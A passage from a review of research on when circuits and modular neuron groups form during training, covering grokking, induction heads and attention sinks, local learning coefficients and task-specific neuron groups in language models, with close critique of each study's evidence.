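| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | A general method for addition grows alongside them |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers |

Test accuracy jumped only during clean-up, but the researchers could follow the circuit before then because it relied on several frequencies, like the solution described earlier. They removed those frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training data. This loss rose during circuit formation while the ordinary training loss stayed low, so the network was depending more on the circuit. When they kept only those frequencies, the loss began to fall before the ordinary test loss did.

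An invented example shows how a circuit can grow without changing accuracy. Suppose memorisation gives a wrong answer to each new question a misleading score between 4 and 6, while the circuit gives the right answer a score that grows steadily from 0 to 10. Test accuracy stays at zero until the circuit's score reaches 4, then climbs to 100% by the time it reaches 6, so all of the improvement occurs during one-fifth of the circuit's growth. Clean-up makes the jump even sharper, because it lowers the misleading scores while the circuit is growing.

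Weight decay favours the circuit because the circuit uses one set of weights for every question, whereas memorisation needs extra weight for each training example. Once the circuit can produce the training answers, the network can shrink the weights that store memorised answers without increasing its loss. The circuit therefore forms while the memorised solution is still in place, and for a while the two are redundant on the training data.

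The drawback of this method is that researchers must already know how the finished circuit works. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tried to avoid this by measuring synergy and redundancy among neurons. Synergy is information that only a combination of neurons provides, and redundancy here means information that several neurons share. For *n* variables, their measure is

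Ω = (*n* − 2)*H* + Σ (*H*ⱼ − *H*₋ⱼ)

where *H* is the entropy of all the variables together, *H*ⱼ is the entropy of variable *j* alone, and *H*₋ⱼ is the entropy of the others. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Three copies of one coin toss give Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, which indicates redundancy. Two separate tosses and a third bit that records whether they match give Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, which indicates synergy.

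The second case works like the error-correcting code described earlier, so Ω can classify a system as synergistic even when the system still works after losing any one part. A network with low redundancy on this measure may therefore not need every neuron.

Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using five seeds for each experiment. They sorted the neurons into ten groups by similarity and searched the combinations of groups for the strongest synergy and redundancy. With low weight decay, redundancy started high and synergy started low. Synergy then rose as redundancy fell, both dropped, and both rose again. Finally, synergy fell and redundancy rose while test accuracy improved. With higher weight decay, synergy peaked only once before this last phase, and the networks generalised sooner.

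In both cases, the neurons began to work in combination before the network generalised, which is consistent with circuits forming before clean-up. Clauw and colleagues also found that an early peak in synergy might indicate whether a network will grok at all, but they say that confirming this requires more models and statistical tests.

They then isolated the groups with the highest synergy and trained them with the other neurons set to zero. These subnetworks generalised about as well as the full network, and in one case sooner. But where synergy had peaked only once, the remaining neurons performed similarly when trained alone. The measure therefore detected a change in how neurons worked together but did not clearly identify a separate module responsible for generalisation.

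### Learning a rule system in stages

Grokking involves one general rule, but some tasks require several. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) uses a game called Alchemy, in which potions change a stone's colour, size, roundness and reward value. Each version of the game has eight stones, arranged like the corners of a cube. Each of three pairs of opposite potions moves a stone back and forth along one direction of the cube.

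The researchers gave examples from an unfamiliar version to a transformer with about two million parameters and asked it to predict the effect of another potion. In one experiment, they left out every example of one potion pair. This cut the cube into two halves of four stones each, and the correct answer was always in the opposite half from the starting stone. They trained each model from three random starts for up to 1,000 epochs and analysed only the runs that became nearly perfect.

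The model learned in three stages. Between about epochs 20 and 100, it learned to choose only from the eight stones in the current version, out of 108 possible. Between epochs 100 and 240, it learned to pick the right stone whenever it picked the correct half, but it had not yet learned which half was correct. It learned to pick the correct half between epochs 220 and 320.

It seems odd that the model could find the right stone within a half before it could find the right half. The explanation is that it had learned something else. Potions move stones only to neighbouring corners, and the reward values help to show which stones are neighbours. Each stone has three neighbours, two in its own half and one in the other. An idealised model that guesses at random would score as follows:

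| The model guesses among | Correct half | Right stone, if the half is correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight stones | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| The three neighbours | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| The one neighbour in the other half | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Learning about neighbours makes the second score perfect and the first one worse. The real model's accuracy at choosing the correct half did dip between about epochs 100 and 200. The model had learned to find neighbours, but someone who saw only the rise in the second score might conclude that it had formed a module for choosing within a half.

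Saha and colleagues also asked models to predict the result of several potions in a row after seeing the effect of each potion on its own. The models first learned which stones were in the current version, then which of those stones a sequence of that length could reach, and then the exact answer. Each stage came at about the same point in training for sequences of two to five potions. In the reverse task, where the models had to work out the effects of single potions from sequences, longer sequences delayed learning.

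All these scores measure what the model can do, not which parts of it are responsible. The researchers got more direct evidence about the parts by freezing individual layers for certain periods of training. Freezing a layer at the wrong time substantially delayed or prevented a stage, so each layer had a limited period when it needed to be trainable. This shows when a stage requires changes in a layer, but the layer may not contain a separate module for that stage.

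### What comes first?

The evidence that function separates before structure comes mainly from Tomoda and colleagues, who tracked both. They found the same order in two tasks and two kinds of recurrent network, but their information penalty acted directly on activity, which favored function separating first. A penalty that acts directly on connections might reduce the delay or reverse the order. Shi and colleagues used such a penalty but tracked only the functional role of weights during training, so their results don't show whether it does.

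Whether modules appear before good performance depends partly on how researchers measure performance. In grokking, the general circuit grows after training accuracy is already near 100% but before test accuracy jumps. It grows before the jump partly because accuracy improves only when the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones. The loss similarly stays nearly flat early in the S-shaped curves of the previous section.

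The negative correlation in Gu and colleagues' networks is a reason not to treat modularity as a general sign of progress. A particular circuit can still be necessary for a skill even if a higher overall Q is not. Testing whether a circuit is necessary requires an intervention, such as preventing it from forming while letting the rest of the network learn. If the skill still appeared at the usual time, either the circuit's earlier growth was a coincidence or another part of the network took its place.

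## When do attention circuits appear in language models?

The networks in the previous section learned tasks that researchers had designed, but language models learn from ordinary text, so nobody knows in advance which circuits will form. The induction circuit appears so regularly that researchers have measured when it forms in many models. It is a pair of attention heads that continues a sequence by repeating what followed the same sequence earlier in the text.

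### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "Otto", "Brandt", "sneezed", "and", "Otto". An induction circuit makes "Brandt" a likely next token in three steps:

1. At "Brandt", a previous-token head in an early layer reads the token one position back and stores a copy of it. The position now holds two facts: its own token is "Brandt", and the token before it was "Otto".
2. At the second "Otto", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, searches for an earlier position whose preceding token was "Otto". It finds the position of "Brandt".
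3. The induction head copies the token from that position, which raises the score of "Brandt".

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even if they never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore use repeated strings of random tokens to test for induction heads.

An ordinary attention head could not do this alone. It determines which earlier positions to attend to by comparing their contents with the current position, and in the first layer the second position contains only "Brandt". Matching on "Otto" would lead the head to the first "Otto", so it would copy "Otto" instead of "Brandt". Two heads in the same layer could not do it either, because they run in parallel and neither can use the other's output. The induction head can't find the right position until a previous-token head works, and this kind of dependence produced the S-shaped curves described earlier.

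### The original finding

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss (in nats) was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This difference was less than 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

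Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve, which was flattening out during the rest of training, also had a bump there, where loss briefly fell faster. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained for this study, the window came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

To test whether the link was more than coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form in a single layer. They let each head mix a position's key, which the head uses to decide where to attend, with the preceding position's key. This makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. This is good evidence that the need for two layers had been limiting in-context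 learning.

They also removed individual heads from small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In those with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but their share of the total was harder to determine because the MLP layers could interact with the heads. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the large models, where the evidence was mainly that the changes happened together. They acknowledge that large models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this point, in which case induction heads would be one of several new circuits, and others might contribute more.

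*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar transition in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The model's loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed. After that, cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Those heads had contributed directly to the answers earlier in training, so the model had replaced one way of solving the task with another.

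### Induction heads and attention sinks

Many heads in a trained language model put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. This is called an attention sink. A head's attention always adds up to 100%, so the first token may be a convenient place to put attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined whether sinks and induction heads form at the same time.

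Xu used public checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The paper describes ten checkpoints per model but lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier position at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline position, and as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30 times the baseline.

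Because of the gaps between checkpoints, each date is really an interval. In billions of tokens, the intervals are:

| Threshold | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | before 20 |
| At least half of all heads are sinks | 80–300 | 117–264 | 104–419 |

Xu uses the end of each interval as the date and concludes that sinks formed after 11.5 times as much training as induction heads in OLMo and 21 times as much in OLMoE. The intervals are consistent with any factor from 5 to 26 for OLMo. For OLMoE, the factor is at least 5 and has no upper limit, because the first public checkpoint already contained the induction heads. At these thresholds, induction heads therefore clearly formed before sinks, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

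The thresholds are also very unequal, since the one for induction heads requires three heads and the one for sinks requires half the heads in the model. When Pythia first had three induction heads, 10.9% of its heads were already sinks, and OLMoE had some sinks at its first checkpoint. The first sinks may have formed alongside the first induction heads, but their spread through most of the model clearly came later.

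Even the induction dates are less precise than they look. A separate test of Pythia at about 2.1 billion tokens found a head that gave the right position 125 times the baseline attention, so at least one induction head existed well before 6.3 billion tokens. For OLMo, the paper reports three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but one of the three final heads crossed the threshold only at the last checkpoint. The paper also reports that no others dropped out, which would leave two heads at 23 billion tokens.

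Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and never in the first two. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), an earlier paper in the same project, also reports no sinks in those two layers in any model it examined. Xu suggests that a sink has no use until earlier layers have combined information from several positions, but does not test this.

### A stable function with changing parts

The heads that carry out induction can change after the function appears. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Of the heads found at either point, only about a third were found at both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

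Ablation showed that some of these heads were no longer part of the circuit. In Pythia, removing the heads that would later lose the induction pattern initially lowered accuracy on the repeated-token test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all of these heads had become sinks, and removing them had no effect on accuracy. The two OLMoE heads had instead become duplicate-token heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token. Removing one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop because the model's accuracy on this test was by then only about 4–5%. Olsson and colleagues had found signs in GPT-2 of a second kind of induction circuit that uses a duplicate-token head, so this OLMoE head may have taken on a different role in the circuit.

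A date for "the induction circuit" can therefore mean two things. At the first checkpoint where some head passes the test, the function has appeared. At the first checkpoint where all the final members pass, the circuit has its lasting parts:

| Model | First induction heads | All final members present |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 billion tokens | 80 billion |
| OLMo | 10 billion | 3,048 billion |
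| OLMoE | 20 billion or earlier | 1,677 billion |

### Measuring degeneracy during training

Tests for induction heads can find only induction heads. The local learning coefficient, which appeared earlier as an exponent in the argument about degeneracy, can signal a change without anyone having to specify the circuit in advance. It is the number of times that the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings halves when the permitted rise in loss halves. With two weights, for example:

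| Loss near the solution | Coefficient | Volume left after halving the permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 50% |
| *w*₁², with *w*₂ free | 1/2 | 71% |
| *w*₁⁴, with *w*₂ free | 1/4 | 84% |

When the coefficient is low, the weights can change a lot without hurting the model's performance much, so the solution is highly degenerate. A high coefficient means the weights must be set more precisely, which is why researchers also treat the coefficient as a measure of complexity.

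Researchers can't calculate the volume directly for a transformer, so they estimate the coefficient by making many small random changes to a checkpoint's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low and the weights close to where they started. The estimate is proportional to the average rise in loss. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at a minimum in the middle of training. The estimates seem stable in practice, but their exact values are uncertain.

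### Stages of development

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model between the boundaries. Each training step used about 102,000 tokens, which gives the following dates:

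| Stage | Steps | Billions of tokens | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | The model predicts from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | It learns common phrases and starts to use word order |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.7 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.7–5.1 | The researchers found no major change |

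The previous-token heads became visible before the induction heads, as the mechanism requires, though they continued to strengthen during stage 4. The heads that would later form the circuit had already begun to write to and read from the same internal directions in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

The coefficient fell during stage 3, so by this measure the model became simpler while a circuit was forming. Saddle-to-saddle theory does not account for this fall, because it describes a network that learns increasingly complex solutions. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that interactions between heads are involved but leave the question open. Their results show that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in the model, but not that one causes the other.

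### Heads that start alike and diverge

A coefficient for the whole model cannot show which part has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculated a separate coefficient for each of the model's 16 heads by varying that head's weights and holding the other weights fixed.

The curves for the heads were similar at first and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups largely matched the heads' eventual functions, which they had identified separately. In the second layer, induction heads formed one group, and the remaining heads mostly memorised multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Heads with simple general rules, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many multigrams. This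 evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because each layer had only eight heads and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. However, groups based on one run also fit three further seeds with few exceptions.

Measuring on different text revealed finer divisions. The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on the general training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, so the two heads were not simply redundant.

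Some heads also changed function during training. At step 8,500, one first-layer head was important for a particular set of multigrams. By the end of training, removing it mainly affected bracket matching, as did removing a certain second-layer head. Wang and colleagues then removed only the first-layer multigram heads' influence on that second-layer head. Late in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets, which suggests that heads that had memorised sequences separately had come to work together.

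The architecture had already separated these heads before they specialised, since designers set the number of heads and the boundaries between them. The divergence shows when heads take on different functions, but it doesn't show training dividing a uniform set of neurons.

### Grammar in masked language models

Masked language models fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Some of their attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern called syntactic attention structure. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) found that these models acquire the pattern suddenly. Hoogland and colleagues note that two measures of complexity spike at the same time. One is Fisher information, which reflects how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's predictions. The other is the number of independent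 directions that the model's internal representations occupy.

The complexity measures fall again after the spike, much as the local learning coefficient falls in stage 3 of the small model. Complexity may therefore generally rise and then fall as attention circuits form, but two kinds of model and three measures are too few to establish a rule.

### Are the transitions really sharp?

A smooth change can look sudden if the measure responds only near the end, as test accuracy does in grokking. This partly explains why the induction circuit seems to appear suddenly. Its heads begin to connect in stage 2, but the usual test for induction heads detects nothing until stage 4. A researcher who measured those connections would date the start earlier and see a more gradual change.

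The bump in the loss is harder to explain away, because the loss is the quantity that training minimises and involves no threshold. The bump means that learning did speed up for a while. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models about every 50 million tokens, which gave them about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens. These are enough to show that the transition is a fast rise rather than a jump, and that it takes up a fifth of these models' short training run.

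The timing is much less precise for the large models because the researchers saved checkpoints only each time the number of steps doubled. Most of these models have one checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, and only the second falls inside the reported window of 2.5 to 5 billion. These checkpoints can show that much changed in a short part of training, but not whether it changed abruptly within that part.

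The choice of axis matters too. Xu describes the spread of sinks as sharp in OLMo, where their share of heads jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, and as gradual in OLMoE, where it rose from 3.5% to 42.2% between 20 and 104 billion. Dividing each rise by the tokens it took gives a different impression:

| Model | Percentage points per billion tokens | Percentage points per doubling of tokens |
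|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.43 | 54 |
| OLMoE | 0.46 | 16 |

OLMo's rise is more than three times as steep as OLMoE's on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the token count takes up the same space, but slightly slower per token. OLMoE's increase still slowed at a much lower level and took until 419 billion tokens to reach 50.8%. Xu attributes OLMoE's gentler curve to its mixture-of-experts design, but comparing one run of each model cannot rule out other causes.

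Setting stage boundaries involves similar choices. Hoogland and colleagues looked for places where the coefficient stopped changing relative to the logarithm of training time. They say the results depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count. The changes inside the model are evidence that the stages are meaningful, but exactly where each stage starts and ends depends partly on the method.

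### Do the dates agree?

The dates for induction heads are fairly close in most of the models, even though their sizes differ by a factor of thousands:

| Models | Parameters | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | 3 million | 0.87–1.7 |
| Olsson and colleagues, large models | 13 million to 13 billion | 2.5–5 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 1.1–6.3 |
| OLMo | 1 billion | 10–23 |
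| OLMoE | 7 billion, about 1 billion active | before 20 |

OLMo is the clearest exception, though its date is later partly because Xu required three heads. The tests for induction heads also vary between rows, so differences of a few billion tokens may come from the tests rather than the models.

The timings agree less when measured in training steps instead of tokens. Olsson and colleagues' small models formed induction heads after roughly 1,000 to 3,000 steps, while Hoogland and colleagues' model formed them after 8,500 to 17,000 steps. The ranges overlap when measured in tokens because Hoogland and colleagues' model used about a tenth as many tokens per step.

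Some of the similarity in timing across Olsson and colleagues' models could come from shared training conditions. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. In the small models, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls inside their transition window. Small models trained only on books went through the same transition, so the transition does not depend on one particular dataset.

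There is little evidence about how much the timing varies between seeds. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models once, and Xu did the same. Hoogland and colleagues repeated their small model with different seeds and found the first four stages in all five runs, although the last stage sometimes split further. But when Wang and colleagues compared four runs of the same model, the third stage was sometimes missing. All four runs developed induction heads, but two runs had two heads and the others had only one.

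## When do groups of neurons specialise in language models?

A dense language model's architecture divides attention into heads but doesn't divide the MLP neurons into groups. A large model has more than a million of these neurons, and any groups with different functions must form during training. There is now fairly good evidence that such groups exist in fully trained models, but much less about when they form.

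### Groups in finished models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four abilities that neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

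Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed in one detail and had different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers scored every neuron using attribution patching. They multiplied the change in a neuron's activity between the two prompts by the effect of a small change in that activity on the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron therefore scores high only if it responds to the changed detail and influences the answer.

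For each task, they listed the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Two random lists of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain had only about 23% of their lists in common, so the groups are real but loose.

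Han and colleagues then changed the activity of one task's top neurons and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. A model had to answer both prompts in a pair correctly to score. The domains differed considerably:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
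|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal tasks make up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, and many of these tasks are the same sums written in digits or in words. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

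The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. The main experiment replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the other prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues also tried replacing it with the neuron's average activity, which removes information without pushing the model towards the wrong answer. This reduced the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 points to 1.8, while the loss in other domains was 0.6 points. These neurons carry the distinction between the two answers, but the model performs almost as well without them, perhaps because other neurons can serve the same function.

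Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. Automatic clustering recovered the four domains much better from neuron overlaps than from the text of the prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78 and clustering by the best text measure scored 0.39. Similar wording therefore can't easily account for the whole result. It probably accounts for some of it, because the remaining effect of domain was smallest after the researchers controlled for the similarity of whole sentences.

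### Does a model need the skill first?

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social reasoning pairs. Its reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

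The researchers conclude that the finer division depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Attribution patching identifies neurons that help a model distinguish between two answers. If the detail that changes the answer barely affects GPT-2, the method will find little, even if GPT-2's neurons are already grouped by subject. GPT-2 also differs from the other six models in size and training data, and unlike them, it wasn't later trained to follow instructions.

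Following one model through training would remove most of these differences. Han and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results don't show whether the reasoning groups form before, during or after the rise in accuracy.

### Groups settle before individual neurons

The first detailed study of timing used smaller models. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, trained two models for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000. One was a Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts in every second layer, and the other was T5, a dense model. After training, they divided the neurons in each of T5's layers into 16 groups based on correlations between the neurons, without changing the model.

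They then measured how well each neuron's activity distinguished between two kinds of text. The full set of 576 tests covered word meaning, factual knowledge and language tasks such as recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. A group's score on a test was the average of its neurons' scores.

A group counted as functional if it contained significantly more of the best neurons for one kind of test than expected by chance. In a fully trained T5, 34% of groups were functional for word meaning, 21% for factual knowledge and 12% for the language tasks, compared with 25%, 6% and 1% of random groups of the same size. The advantage over random groups was therefore fairly small for word meaning. In an untrained T5, random groups qualified less than 2% of the time.

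When Zhang and colleagues followed their own two models through training, the share of functional groups rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. The rise was slower in the Switch Transformer, where the share fluctuated strongly around step 20,000. The researchers suggest that this model is harder to train because experts that the router does not choose receive no gradient.

To find out when the groups settled, Zhang and colleagues ranked the groups by their score on each test and compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training (30,000 steps) for groups and after about 75% (150,000 steps) for individual neurons. They conclude that training builds a coarse modular structure first and refines the functions of individual neurons later.

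An average over many neurons is steadier than any one of them, so even meaningless groups might appear to settle before individual neurons do. However, the real groups settled faster than random ones. The T5 groups were taken from the final checkpoint, but neurons that ended up in the same group were already good at related tests early in training.

But "settled" here means only that a group is changing slowly. Training had 34 intervals left after step 30,000. If the ranking kept a correlation of 0.9 across each interval and the changes were independent, the ranking at step 30,000 would have a correlation of only 0.9³⁴, or about 0.03, with the final ranking. The actual correlations kept rising, so the drift was probably much smaller, but comparing each checkpoint with the final one would have been a more direct test.

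*The Stability of Singular Distribution* reports that, in several kinds of language model, the relative strengths of the directions in a weight matrix settle early in training while the weights themselves continue to change. This is a loose parallel to specialisation, since it doesn't involve groups of neurons.

### Overlap in an untrained model

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) looked much more closely at the beginning of training. They twice trained a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, applying attribution patching after every step of about 2.1 million tokens. Their 14 tasks followed those of Han and colleagues and tested language, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

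The main result concerns two grammar tasks in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural noun after a word such as "that" or "those". One task uses regular nouns ("boy" or "boys"), and the other uses irregular ones ("axis" or "axes"). Li and Li listed the top 1% of neurons for each task (983 of 98,304) and measured what fraction of the neurons on one list were also on the other.

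The two lists shared 15.3% of their neurons before the first training step, against about 1% expected by chance. The list for a third task, which placed an adjective before the noun ("this bad dish", "these bad dishes"), shared less than 3% with either of the others. Li and Li call the division between tasks "pre-carved" because it existed before training.

The reported overlap is 3.6 times a baseline of 4.2%, which is the average overlap between the adjective task and the other two after one training step. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the fact that the regular and irregular tasks resemble each other more than either resembles the adjective task.

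An untrained model can't choose the right noun, so its shared neurons don't yet serve a grammatical function and aren't a module in the sense used here. The overlap may simply come from the similarity of the prompts. In both the regular and irregular tasks, the prompt ends just before the noun, with "that" in one version and "those" in the other. With random weights, some neurons will happen to respond differently to these two words, whichever noun comes next.

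Neurons in the first layer made up about 40% of the lists for the regular and irregular tasks, but their scores in the adjective task were exactly zero. Pythia's architecture could explain the zeros. Each layer's MLP neurons work in parallel with its attention heads rather than after them, so MLP neurons in the first layer receive only the current token. In the adjective task, that token is the same adjective, such as "bad", in both prompts, so these neurons' activity can't differ between the prompts and their scores must be zero.

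One of Li and Li's experiments doesn't fit this explanation neatly. When they inserted a random word or a punctuation mark between the determiner ("that" or "those") and the noun, the number of first-layer neurons on the list barely changed. If the last token was then the same in both prompts, the number should have fallen to zero. Li and Li don't resolve this contradiction. They also acknowledge that there are no circuits at step 0, only a statistical alignment between the inputs, the random weights and the output layer.

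The overlap at step 0 is most useful as a baseline, as with the untrained image classifiers of Lange and colleagues. Only changes from it can be evidence that training has created a module.

### Two jumps in the first 200 million tokens

The overlap between the regular and irregular tasks did change. In both runs, it rose in two sudden jumps:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First jump | Steps 23–25, up 8.0 points | Steps 18–19, up 6.7 points |
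| Tokens | 48–52 million | 38–40 million |
| Second jump | Steps 74–75, up 14.2 points | Steps 79–80, up 15.4 points |
| Tokens | 155–157 million | 166–168 million |

In the second run, the overlap was 13% to 16% for the first 17 steps and 53% to 61% after the second jump. This large increase from the untrained baseline is good evidence that learning made the two tasks depend more on the same neurons.

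The evidence that the increase came in jumps is weaker. The second jump in the second run was 20.4 times the typical variation during the quiet first 17 steps, but only 6.2 times the variation over the whole run. The measurements in that run also alternated between two slots, one for odd steps and one for even steps, which created an artificial two-step pattern. Both jumps fall between an odd and an even step, and Li and Li did not correct for the difference between the slots. That difference may have made the jumps look sharper, although it does not explain why the overlap stayed high afterwards.

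Changes this large did not always last. Around steps 114–116 of the second run, the measurements showed an unexplained drop of 15 points, then an equal recovery. In the first run, the overlap fell back to 19% about ten steps after the first jump, then recovered to 30%.

The cause of the jumps is also unclear. The learning rate was still rising, so each step could change the weights more than the one before. In the second run, the learning rate more than tripled between the two jumps, but the second jump was only a little more than twice the size of the first. Li and Li take this as evidence that the learning rate doesn't explain the second jump, but they did not train a model with a different learning rate schedule. Both runs also used the same data in the same order, so particular batches could have triggered jumps at similar times.

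The group of shared neurons kept changing as it grew. In the second run, the two lists had 405 neurons in common at step 24 and 518 at step 80, but only 165 neurons were shared at both steps. The induction circuits in the previous section also changed their parts, although over a far longer period. A formation time based on the number of shared neurons would not reflect this turnover.

The difference in gradient between the tasks doesn't show that competition from one group of neurons prevented the other from forming. Neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks received more than twice as much gradient as those on the adjective task's list, but the weight updates were about equal, probably because the Adam optimizer evens out such differences.

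These results cover one grammatical construction in two runs of one small model. They rely on attribution scores rather than ablations, so they don't show that the shared neurons had become necessary for either task.

### A prediction for a larger model

The physical-reasoning tasks, by contrast, overlapped with one another about as much as with other tasks, except for a brief rise at steps 19–23. Their loss fell only from 5.55 to 5.14 over the first 85 steps, so the model had barely begun to learn them. Li and Li propose that overlap rises above its baseline only in domains that the model is learning.

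They have pre-registered a test of this idea on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, meaning that they fixed the criteria before collecting the data. They expect groups for physical reasoning to form in this model, because they report seeing such groups in the public 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia but not in the 1.4-billion version. They describe that evidence as second-hand. The test has three conditions:

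1. The loss on physical tasks falls steadily to below 90% of its starting value.
2. The overlap measure rises above 1.5 times its baseline for at least five steps, without falling back to 1.2 or below.
3. The rise in overlap comes after the start of learning.

If the model learned the skill without developing the overlap, the skill would not require this kind of module. The hypothesis would also fail if the overlap developed but the model did not learn the skill. The researchers also predict that the neurons for physical reasoning will lie in deeper layers than those for grammar.

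The prediction gives the order of events but not the training step at which each one happens. The protocol begins with 50 steps, or about 105 million tokens, which is probably too early for the model to learn physical reasoning. The main test therefore depends on a longer run planned for later. The paper reports no measurements from the 2.8-billion-parameter experiment.

### When features appear

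Researchers can also follow features, which can persist even if the neurons that represent them change. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, tracked features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe the activity of all the checkpoints with one shared list of features. Only a few features are active for any piece of text. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present there. A length near zero means the checkpoint lacks the feature.

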